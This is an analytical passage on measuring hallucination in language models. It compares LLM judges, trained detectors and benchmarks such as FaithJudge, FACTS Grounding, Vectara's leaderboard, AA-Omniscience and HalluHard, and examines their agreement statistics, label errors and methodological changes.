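Checking summaries claim by claim had mixed results. Tamber and colleagues used a language model to split summary sentences into claims, then ran seven trained detectors on the claims and on the whole summaries. All seven did better with claims on FaithBench, but five did better with whole summaries on AggreFact. Checking each claim separately makes a small error easier to catch, but it also gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

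The prompted models were given a different prompt when they judged claim by claim, so the effect of the prompt is hard to separate from the effect of splitting summaries into claims. GPT-4o and o3-mini averaged about 3 to 4 points lower on claims than on whole summaries. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, averaged 67.8% on claims and less than 59% with either of the other prompts, perhaps because a short claim is easier for a weak model to check.

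### Showing the judge human annotations

FaithJudge, the method that Tamber and colleagues propose, gives the judge human annotations of other summaries of the same article. It works in three steps:

1. People annotate summaries of an article by several models. They mark each suspect passage, link it to the relevant part of the article, and label it unwanted, benign or questionable.
2. When a new summary of that article needs a verdict, the prompt includes the earlier summaries and their annotations.
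3. The judge labels the new summary as consistent or hallucinated.

*FaithBench* has ten annotated summaries per article, so Tamber and colleagues could test the method by hiding the annotations of one summary and showing the judge the other nine as examples. The table compares each model's best balanced accuracy without examples to its score with them.

| Judge | Without examples | With annotated examples |
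|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |

A majority vote among several judges reached only about 80%, so Tamber and colleagues chose o3-mini as the sole judge. Its verdicts on all 750 summaries show what the 84.0% leaves out:

| Human label | Judged consistent | Judged hallucinated | Share flagged |
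|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 | 81% |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 | 57% |
| Benign | 50 | 34 | 40% |
| Consistent | 176 | 27 | 13% |

The 84.0% is the average of the judge's accuracy on the first and last rows, and it excludes the 151 summaries in between, a fifth of the total. Balanced accuracy falls to 76.7% if benign and questionable summaries count as acceptable, and to 79.4% if they count as hallucinated. The judge flagged 56% of all summaries. The human rate is 53% if only unwanted summaries count, 62% if questionable ones are added, and 73% if benign ones are added too, so whether the judge is too strict or too lenient depends on which labels count as hallucination.

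Annotated examples could help the judge by showing what kinds of additions the annotators considered acceptable, a standard it could apply to any article. They could also help by showing which facts in this article models tend to get wrong. If one summary confuses two people, an annotation of that mistake makes it easy to spot in the next summary.

Some of the evidence favours the second explanation. When Tamber and colleagues asked the judge for three labels instead of two, it labelled 51 of the 84 benign summaries consistent, 23 unwanted and only 10 benign, even though its examples included benign passages. In another test, adding examples raised sensitivity noticeably and lowered specificity slightly. The examples could have had this effect by showing the judge where to look for errors, or simply by making it stricter. Giving the judge annotated summaries of other articles would distinguish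 the explanations better, because those examples would teach the conventions without revealing the errors.

The annotated *FaithBench* summaries come from ten models released by 2024, and the 84.0% is accuracy on those same models. If a newer model makes mistakes that none of the ten made, the annotated examples may help the judge less.

The method also helped on RAGTruth, whose articles were not selected for disagreement. Compared with the FACTS prompt, annotated examples raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries, from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions, and from 75.1% to 85.1% on business descriptions written from structured data.

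Tamber and colleagues then had three judges, all with annotated examples, score 511 responses from each of three models. On each part of the human-labelled data, the judges' balanced accuracies were within five points of one another. Their hallucination rates were much further apart:

| Model that wrote the responses | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
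| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

The hallucination rate for o3-mini's responses more than triples between the most lenient judge and the strictest. No judge ranked its own responses first, and Gemini 2.0 Flash placed o3-mini's slightly ahead of its own. Three models are too few for a strong test of whether judges favour their own responses.

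### FACTS Grounding's panel of judges

If judges favour their own writing, a company's judge could give that company's models higher scores. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tried to reduce this problem by using judges from three companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Each judge decides whether a response is fully grounded in a document supplied with the request. A separate check disqualifies responses that do not properly address the request, because a model could otherwise score well with evasive answers. The model's score is then the average of the three judges' results.

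Jacovi and colleagues found that models generally rated their own outputs higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average. This gap may partly reflect better outputs rather than favouritism. Comparing a judge's ratings of its own outputs with other judges' ratings of the same outputs would separate the two more cleanly.

Averaging the three judges' scores would reduce a bonus of 3.23 points from one judge to about 1.1 points. Models whose makers have no judge on the panel would still be at a disadvantage, but all eight models in the original comparison came from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which each have one. A voting method that merged six rankings, one from each judge for each of the benchmark's public and private halves, produced the same final order as the average score.

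Google later replaced the judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of the benchmark with the same requests, and reports how candidate judges performed on a private set of 320 labelled responses. The published precision and recall imply that 68 of the responses were ungrounded, and they are enough to work out each judge's errors:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, out of 68 | Grounded responses rejected, out of 252 | Agreement with labels | Reported hallucination rate |
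|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 42 | 75.3% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12 | 17 | 77.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 13 | 76.9% | 6.3% |

According to the labels, 21.3% of the responses are ungrounded. A judge that passed every response would therefore agree with 78.8% of the labels, more than any of these five judges did. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a member of the first panel, agreed with the labels most often of the judges in the table but caught fewer than one in five ungrounded responses. GPT-5 agreed least often and caught the most ungrounded responses.

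The benchmark's designers chose judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded responses, to avoid rewarding judges that pass nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash (65.3) and GPT-5 (65.2) are almost tied on this measure, though the hallucination rates they report differ by more than 12 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes close to the true rate because the 42 grounded responses it wrongly flagged roughly offset the 35 ungrounded responses it missed. With the same error rates, it would report about 18% for a model whose true rate was 5%.

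### Validations published in 2026

Several studies report much higher agreement, usually on narrower tasks. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) asks coding models for impossible things, such as an example that uses a software package nobody has published, and has a judge decide whether they invented an answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks models about both invented and real people, places and products. *ListQA* (2026) asks questions whose answers are lists, and its judge marks each item separately.

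Other studies gave the judge harder decisions. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had a judge classify citation errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, some of them very long. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) used a judge to check single claims from the FActScore data.

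| What the judge decided | Judge | Human-labelled sample | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity: did the model answer or refuse? (Lu and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 responses | 100% | not given |
| Impossible coding request: hallucinated, refused or correct? (Dasu and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 138 responses | 94% | 0.91 |
| Is this list item correct? (*ListQA*) | GPT-OSS-120B | 3,313 items | 92.8% | 0.79 |
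| Real entity: correct, hallucinated or refused? (Lu and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 120 responses | 83.3% | 0.75 |
| What kind of error is in this citation field? (Rao and Callison-Burch) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 521 fields | 80.4% | 0.67 |
| Is this claim factual? (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*) | GPT-5 nano | 200 claims | 76.5% and 77.0% with two people | not given |
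| Is this answer faithful to the documents? (TRIVIA+) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | test answers from a set of 3,224 | 74.9% | about 0.49 |

The last kappa is a calculation from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

Lu and colleagues used the same judge for both results. For invented entities, any specific answer is a hallucination, so the judge only had to detect whether the model gave one. For real entities, it also had to compare the answer with a reference, and agreement fell to 83.3%. The drop reflects harder examples as well as a harder decision, because the real-entity sample deliberately included questions with ambiguous or changing answers, such as who runs a company.

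Dasu and colleagues also gave the coding judge a note for each request explaining why the request was impossible. The judge therefore had to identify what the response did, but not which packages exist. On the finer question of how a model hallucinated, such as whether it gave a warning first or solved a different problem without saying so, the judge matched the human labels in only 67% of 42 cases.

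The 94% may also be somewhat inflated. Dasu and colleagues labelled the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, but then re-examined every case where they disagreed with the judge. As in Atasoy and colleagues' study, rechecking only the disagreements could not reveal mistakes that the people and the judge shared. Dasu and colleagues had also calibrated six of the judge's decision rules against human labels. Measuring agreement on new responses, without re-examining the labels afterwards, would be a stricter test.

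Medicine has by far the largest collection of validations of model judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. In the studies that checked the judge against people, agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. The judges rated qualities ranging from diagnostic reasoning to the empathy of a reply, so this finding is only indirect evidence about hallucination.

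The medical studies also used different statistics, including percent agreement, kappa and correlation, so a single typical figure is hard to interpret. A judge that scored every answer exactly 10 points too low would still correlate perfectly with the experts. Percent agreement can also make a mediocre judge look good. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on general tasks. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human labels but had a kappa of only 0.51. Across the 21 judges, percent agreement on that benchmark was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa.

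### When the judge and the annotator follow different rules

Some disagreements do not involve a mistake by either side. In the citation study, for example, Rao and Callison-Burch traced most of the disagreements to two unstated rules.

Researchers asked three models with web search for the citation details of 931 papers and compared each field, such as the title or year, with publishers' records. Simple matching rules settled 94% of the fields. A model judge classified each remaining value as partially correct if it overlapped meaningfully with the right one, substituted if it did not but clearly came from another paper, and fabricated otherwise. A person then used the same criteria to label a sample of 521 of the judge's decisions, including some from tests of a correction tool.

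The judge and the human annotator disagreed about publication types and DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications). When a model listed a journal article as "misc", the judge called the field fabricated, but the annotator called it partially correct because they considered the types related. The two agreed on only 2 of 39 such fields. A paper can have one DOI as a preprint and another as a journal article. When a model gave the wrong one, the judge treated it as a different paper's DOI, while the annotator treated it as belonging to another version of the same paper.

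These two patterns account for 66 of the 102 disagreements. Excluding the publication type raises kappa from 0.67 to 0.77, and excluding both fields raises it to 0.84. The 0.84 figure helps locate the problem, but it does not validate the full set of labels, which still includes both fields. A better approach would be to add the two missing rules to the judge's instructions and test the judge on new citations.

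The different rules also changed the results. In the sample, the judge called 30% of the fields fabricated, while the person called 21% fabricated. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points, because partially correct, substituted and fabricated fields all count as wrong. A mismatch between rules therefore affects a fabrication rate much more than an accuracy rate based on the same citations.

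The results for single fields also show how much kappa depends on the mix of labels. The judge and the person agreed on titles 96.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54. They agreed on page numbers only 81.5% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.67. Most of the title errors were minor formatting differences, so two labellers would often agree on them by chance.

### When the judge is wrong

To isolate the judge's own mistakes, researchers need a task on which people rarely disagree, so Thakur and colleagues chose trivia questions with short reference answers. Three people labelled 1,200 answers, and each agreed with the majority about 98.5% of the time. Their average Scott's pi, which is Krippendorff's alpha without the correction for sample size, was 0.96. The best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, reached 0.87 or 0.88. Ambiguity cannot explain much of this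 gap, since the people were nearly unanimous.

When Thakur and colleagues submitted a reference answer word for word, several judges sometimes marked it wrong. Llama-2 70B accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". Longer guidelines slightly improved the best judges but made weaker ones agree less with people, perhaps because the weaker ones could not follow so many instructions at once.

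The judges also missed many answers that were too vague. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the vague ones, and Llama-3 70B caught 23% of the vague ones. One answer to a question asking for the five Tudor monarchs gave "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their regnal numbers, which the human guidelines counted as wrong. The judges might have done better with an explicit rule about vagueness, so some of these misses may again come from a difference between the judges' rules and the annotators'.

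Judges that agree with human annotators to almost the same degree can be biased in opposite directions. Thakur and colleagues described each judge by how often it gives the right verdict and how often it labels an answer "correct" the rest of the time. JudgeLM 7B and Mistral 7B had Scott's pi values of 0.65 and 0.66. JudgeLM gave the right verdict 68% of the time and labeled the answer "correct" in 19% of the remaining cases, compared with 70% and 87% for Mistral.

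If JudgeLM and Mistral both judged a model that gets 30% of its answers wrong, JudgeLM would report an error rate of 46% and Mistral would report 25%. JudgeLM would catch 94% of the wrong answers but also reject 26% of the right ones, while Mistral would catch 74% of the wrong answers and reject 4% of the right ones. Even the best judges in the study gave scores up to 5 points away from the human ones.

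A crude method can still rank models well. A program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response had a Scott's pi of 0.64 with human annotators, but its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking. However, the program would do worse if otherwise wrong responses often contained the reference answer.

### When the labels are wrong

On harder tasks, the human labels become less reliable too. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators for TRIVIA+ in two rounds, but a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The length of the documents was a likely cause, since they averaged 9,300 characters and ran to as many as 94,000. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence, took the majority, and gave the whole answer the worst label among its sentences.

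Label errors limit any judge's measured accuracy. If 10% of the final labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%. A judge that is right 90% of the time scores about 82% if its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, because it agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 74.9% on TRIVIA+ is close to the accuracy of a single trained annotator, although the annotators labelled sentences and the judge labelled whole answers.

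Chen and colleagues also ran this judge on three other sets of answers based on documents. The published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to calculate the hallucination rate the judge would report for each set.

| Answers | Agreement with labels | Rate by the labels | Rate by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 81.5% | 50% | 56% |
| RAGTruth | 80.6% | 18% | 32% |
| TRIVIA+ | 74.9% | 35% | 47% |
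| Dolly | 69.7% | 43% | 44% |

The judge agreed with the human labels least often on Dolly, but the hallucination rate it reported there was almost the same as the labelled rate because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out. On RAGTruth, it agreed with 81% of the labels but reported almost twice the labelled rate.

A small model that Chen and colleagues trained on labelled examples classified 99.6% of HaluEval answers correctly, but only 72.7% of TRIVIA+ answers. A language model wrote HaluEval's errors on request, while the hallucinations in TRIVIA+ occurred naturally. The deliberate errors evidently have features that a detector can learn without checking the facts.

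Long documents made detection harder. The judge's F1 score was 0.71 for TRIVIA+ documents under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. The trained model's score fell further, from 0.73 to 0.50. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are, so a different share of hallucinated answers in the long documents could explain some of the drop.

Scoring a judge against a model's labels instead of human labels can greatly overstate its accuracy. Chen and colleagues had a language model label the TRIVIA+ test answers and used those labels to score other judges. A judge prompted with three worked examples was 93.0% accurate against the model's labels but 73.8% accurate against the human labels. A model's labels and a similar judge's verdicts tend to contain the same mistakes, and each shared mistake is counted as correct. When Chen and colleagues instead changed 15% of the human labels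 at random, the judge's measured accuracy fell to 65.6%.

The same concern applies to studies that check judges mainly against each other. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about satellite images, used three judges to find claims that the image did not support. It compared each judge with the other two only on cases where those two agreed, which excludes many of the hardest cases. Kappa was 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.81 for Qwen3-max and 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's low kappa does not show that it is the worst judge, since it could be right where the other two share a mistake. However, the judges ranked in the same order when the study checked a random subset against human labels.

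Comparing the judge with several people is more informative, but small samples limit what the comparison can show. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, two graduate students agreed with each other on 73.0% of 200 claims, and GPT-5 nano agreed with each of them more often. The difference was about 4 points, or 7 or 8 claims, which could easily be chance. The paper concludes that the judge performs as well as individual annotators.

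Disagreement between the students also limits how high the judge could score. If every label is either true or false, the judge can match only one student on each of the 54 claims where they disagreed. Its average agreement with the two students therefore could not exceed 86.5%, however accurate it was. Someone would have to check the evidence for each disputed claim to find out whether the judge or a student was right.

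## Published leaderboards compared

Leaderboards differ in task, prompt, judge and criterion all at once, so readers cannot attribute a gap between two published rates to any one of them. The experiments described earlier used different judges to score the same answers, whereas different leaderboards have only the model in common and often run it with different settings.

The published rates differ greatly, as the table below shows for three models. Vectara published its figures when it launched the current version of its leaderboard in late 2025. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces the HalluHard benchmark, which checks whether cited sources support a model's claims. The last column holds OpenAI's own results. The GPT-6 Astra figure is from an internal hallucination test and was reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). The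 GPT-5 figure is from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Fan and colleagues cite this figure for the GPT-5 family as a whole.

| Model | Vectara | AA-Omniscience | HalluHard | OpenAI's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 50% | – | 4.2% (internal test) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 88% | 61.9% | – |
| GPT-5 | over 10% | 81% | 64.8% | about 1% (LongFact) |

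GPT-6 Astra is newer than the Vectara and HalluHard results. The GPT-5 figures for AA-Omniscience and HalluHard are with reasoning switched on. Without reasoning, GPT-5's HalluHard rate is 71.8%.

Each benchmark measures something different:

| | Vectara | AA-Omniscience | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | summarise a supplied article | answer hard factual questions | answer open-ended questions with citations, over three turns |
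| Judge | HHEM, a trained detector | GPT-5.6 Luna since August 2026 | GPT-5 mini with web search |
| Criterion | faithfulness to the article | agreement with a reference answer | the cited source exists and supports the claim |
| Unit | whole summary | whole answer | single claim, or whole response for coding |
| Denominator | articles the model summarised | responses that were not fully correct | claims the judge could extract and verify, or all coding responses |

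Arithmetic can correct for the different denominators, but not for the other differences between the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's official rate on AA-Omniscience is 88%, which is higher than its rate on HalluHard. Measured as a share of all questions, its AA-Omniscience rate is 40%, which is lower than its rate on HalluHard. The order of the models also depends on the benchmark, as GPT-5 has a lower rate than Gemini 3 Pro on AA-Omniscience but a slightly higher one on HalluHard.

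### OpenAI's internal test

OpenAI's internal figures have the least documentation. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra, gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate a margin of error. A rate of 4.2% would have a 95% margin of about ±1.2 points on 1,000 independent items and about ±2.8 points on 200.

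The published rate also moved within a day. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch announcement from September 2026:

| Time of copy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |

The older model's rate is 2.9 times the newer one's using the first and last figures, and 4.7 times using the middle figures. The gap is similar in both cases, at 8.0 and 7.4 percentage points.

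An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the test run. That variation is small compared with a maths score of 83%, but about as large as a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that builds evaluations, told Forlini that late changes are common before a launch and that randomness in the judge is one possible cause. Chen wants companies to state what changed in the measurement whenever they revise a score.

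Scores are even harder to compare over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its safety test results are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because graders, datasets and policies change. To judge whether OpenAI's models have improved, it is better to use the older model's score from the new announcement than the one published at its launch.

### Vectara's changes of detector and documents

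Vectara has run its leaderboard since late 2023, and replaced its hallucination detector well before it replaced the articles that models summarize. Comparing scores from before and after the first change can therefore show the detector's effect without that of new articles.

| Period | Detector | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| From late 2023 | HHEM-1.0, which reads at most 512 tokens | about 1,000 |
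| From 2024 | HHEM-2.1 | about 1,000 |
| From late 2025 | Vectara's commercial version of HHEM | more than 7,700, of up to 32,000 tokens |

HHEM-2.0 came out between the first two, in April 2024. It removed the length limit and added French and German. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* still used HHEM-2.1 in August 2025.

Even before these changes, the choice of articles affected the comparison. Vectara at first dropped every article that some of the models had refused to summarise. An early version of its *Hallucination Leaderboard* reports that GPT-4 Turbo was comparable to GPT-4 on the remaining articles but about 0.3% worse on the full set, which both models had summarised completely. Both comparisons used the same detector and summaries.

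The later method keeps all the articles and leaves out only a model's own refusals, so each model's rate covers a slightly different set of articles. When Vectara presented the new results, it listed only models that had answered at least 95% of the time, but refusing even 5% of the articles can noticeably lower a model's rate if those are the hard ones. Suppose a model would hallucinate on half of the hardest 5% of articles and on 5.3% of the others. Its rate would be 7.5% if it summarised everything and 5.3% if it refused the hardest 5%.

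The switch from HHEM-1.0 to HHEM-2.1 changed at least some labels. Vectara's announcement of the new detector, *HHEM 2.1*, gives an example in which a summary of a short passage about the film *Boyhood* adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. The passage supports neither claim. HHEM-1.0-Open, the public version of the old detector, scored the summary at 0.9788, close to perfect consistency, and HHEM-2.1 scored it at 0.2576. At the leaderboard's cut-off of 0.5, only HHEM-2.1 labels the summary as hallucinated, though both detectors would pass it at a cut-off of 0.25.

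Vectara chose this example to promote the new detector, so it does not show how often labels changed or in which direction. Rescoring a full set of old summaries would show that. Vectara published the summaries behind the early leaderboard, and its *Hallucination Leaderboard* later linked to an archived copy of the HHEM-1.0 ranking, so anyone could run HHEM-2.1-Open, the public version of the newer detector, on the old summaries and compare the results. Any difference would come from the detector alone. Comparing the archived ranking with a later one would give weaker evidence, because companies may have updated their models and the summaries may be new.

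For the second change, in late 2025, Vectara introduced new articles and a new prompt, and generated new summaries. Outsiders cannot run such a test on this change because they would need the articles, which are private, to rescore the summaries with HHEM-2.1-Open. To separate the causes, Vectara would have to publish at least one intermediate result. Suppose a model scored 2% with the old detector and old articles, 4% when the current detector rescored the same summaries, and 12% on the new articles. The detector would then account for 2 points of the rise, and the new articles and prompt for the other 8. HHEM-1.0 could not be used in a full comparison because most of a 32,000-token article would not fit within its input limit.

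### Higher rates on the new articles

Vectara reports that the new rates are much higher than the old ones. This was intended, because the best models had bunched together at the top of the old leaderboard. On the new one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first with 3.3%, closely followed by models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%.

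The order was quite different in 2024, when OpenAI's models led the first HHEM-2.1 ranking, followed by small models such as Orca-2 and Intel's Neural-chat. But most of the models were different too, so we can't infer much from the two lists about how the new test would have ranked the older models.

Longer and harder articles probably account for part of the rise. The new leaderboard uses the same prompt and detector for every article, and Vectara still found higher rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally higher rates on longer articles. The mix of 3,792 simple articles and 3,939 complex ones therefore affects the overall rate. A model that hallucinated in 5% of summaries of simple articles and 15% of summaries of complex ones would score 10.1%. If three quarters of the articles were simple, it would score 7.5%.

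Longer articles can raise the hallucination rate even if a model makes no more errors per sentence, because the prompt allows a summary to run to 20% of the article's length. At 20 words a sentence, a 500-word article allows a summary of 5 sentences, and a 10,000-word article allows 100. If 1% of sentences were unfaithful, independently of one another, about 5% of the short summaries and 63% of the long ones would contain an error. Models may write less than the limit, so the real effect is likely to be smaller.

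The detector may also make more mistakes on long or complex text, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a trained detector seemed to do on TRIVIA+. A higher rate on technical manuals could therefore mean more hallucinations, more false positives or both. Human labels on a sample of the new summaries would help tell these apart, but Vectara doesn't describe such a check in its announcement.

Small errors by the detector matter most for the models at the top. Suppose it catches half of all hallucinated summaries. The correction formula then gives these true rates:

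| Reported rate | True rate if specificity is 97% | True rate if specificity is 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 13.6% | 22.6% | 26.5% |

Changing the detector's specificity by 2.5 points barely affects how to interpret Gemini 3 Pro's score, but it multiplies the leader's estimated true rate by nearly nine. If specificity differed that much between models, the order of the leading models could change.

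### Vectara's case for its detector

Vectara sells HHEM along with a product that corrects hallucinations, and it ends the leaderboard announcement by offering both. High hallucination rates help sell such products. This is a reason to look for tests by people with no stake in the result, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

In Vectara's own tests on AggreFact and RAGTruth, HHEM-2.1 had a higher F1 score than simply prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (the June 2023 version). It clearly beat every competitor except a claim-checking method that used GPT-4. GPT-4o later did better than HHEM-2.1 in tests by Tamber and colleagues, so the claim that HHEM detects hallucinations better than a model judge applies only to older judges. HHEM is still much faster, taking 0.6 seconds on a 4,096-token text in Vectara's measurements, compared with up to 35 seconds for the claim-checking method.

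Vectara also argues that model judges are unstable. When its researchers repeated a published test of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with the same prompt template, precision and recall nearly swapped values. They suspect that OpenAI had updated the models. But precision and recall would also swap if one team had switched the labels and the models' verdicts in its calculation, so the result is not strong evidence of instability.

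A fixed detector avoids unannounced updates, but Vectara has replaced its own detector more than once. The company also runs a second leaderboard with FaithJudge, the method that gives annotated examples to a model acting as judge. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for twelve selected models, from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. The FaithJudge leaderboard includes answers to questions and descriptions of data as well as summaries, so even Vectara's two leaderboards differ in more than the judge.

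### A new judge and new questions at AA-Omniscience

The judge and the questions in AA-Omniscience changed about two months apart. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. It said it chose the new judge for strong agreement with people. Scores rose slightly, and most models moved by less than one point on the Intelligence Index.

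This is weak evidence that hallucination rates stayed the same. Artificial Analysis changed the judges of two other benchmarks and updated a fourth test in the same release, so the movement in the index combines several effects. In version 5, a 10-point change in the hallucination rate would also move the index by only half a point.

Artificial Analysis then changed the questions in October, with version 1.1. It warns that net scores fell because it removed easy questions, not because the models were worse. It also compared models' net scores on public questions, which a company could have included in training data, with their net scores on private ones. Across 86 models, the correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points. Models therefore do not seem to have gained much from seeing the public questions, although comparing net scores does not test the hallucination rate separately.

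### How HalluHard checks a claim

HalluHard starts from 950 questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Fan and colleagues chose subjects where details are obscure and mistakes have serious consequences. Half of the research questions, for instance, come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. After each answer, another language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

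Each conversation has three answers. For the three subjects other than programming, the judge then works through these steps:

1. A model extracts factual claims, each with its citation. The benchmark scores up to five randomly chosen claims per answer.
2. A planner writes search queries and collects five candidate sources at a time, for up to five rounds. It stops early when it has enough evidence.
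3. The software downloads selected web pages and PDFs in full and keeps the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5 mini decides whether the cited source exists with the details given, and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. If the evidence does not settle the matter, a model with its own web search takes over.

SAFE, the earlier method that checks claims with Google, uses only the short extracts in the search results. Full texts matter because a model can cite a real paper but invent its contents. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

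The judge checks programming answers differently. A function may be defined elsewhere in the same response, so the judge reads the whole response and looks for packages, imports and function calls that do not exist. If it finds even one, the whole response counts as hallucinated.

The headline rate is the average across four subjects, three measured per claim and one, programming, measured per response. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 averages 30.2% and GPT-5.2 with reasoning averages 38.2%, a gap of 8 points. Without programming, the averages are 30.6% and 45.7%, a gap of about 15 points.

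### Validation of HalluHard's judge

Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges with the labels the students agreed on:

| Comparison | Does the cited source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
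| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge did best on the harder decision, at about a third of the cost of the OpenAI model with web search. Its 3-point lead over that model amounts to about four claims, so their order is uncertain. Claims from the same answer also tend to share sources, so the sample is less informative than 120 independent claims would be.

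Chance agreement inflates the agreement figures if most of the claims were unsupported, as they usually are for research questions. If the judge and the students each rejected 80% of the claims, they would agree on 68% by chance, and 87.9% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.62. The validation also covers only one subject. Legal and medical sources may cause different mistakes, and the programming judge follows a different procedure.

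Judging errors of this size cannot explain the high rates on research questions. Even if every disagreement in the validation sample were a false positive, removing them would lower the measured rate by only about 12 points. Claude Opus 4.5's rate on research questions without web search is 84.0%.

### Why HalluHard's rates are so high

The criterion for what counts as a hallucination accounts for much of why the reported rates are so high. Fan and colleagues report the two checks separately for research questions. Both results come from the same answers and the same judge, so comparing them isolates the effect of the criterion, which comparing leaderboards cannot do.

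| Model | Cited source wrong or missing | Claim not supported by the source | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

If the benchmark checked only whether citations were real, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search would have a hallucination rate of 7.0% instead of 29.6%. GPT-5.2 would also rank marginally ahead of Claude, which leads by 23 points under the full criterion. Fan and colleagues observe that Claude cites more encyclopedic sources, while GPT cites more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from search results, so GPT's higher rate may partly reflect the kind of source it chose.

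In HalluHard, a model fails if it states a correct fact but cites the wrong paper, just as it fails if it invents the fact. This criterion is close to faithfulness, except that the model picks the source itself. Fan and colleagues want to measure whether a claim has a basis in what the model learned or was given, and they treat an accurate citation as evidence that it does. A failed citation is weaker evidence that the claim has no basis, because a model may recall a fact without recalling where it came from. Without web search, HalluHard tests whether the model can recall both the fact and its source.

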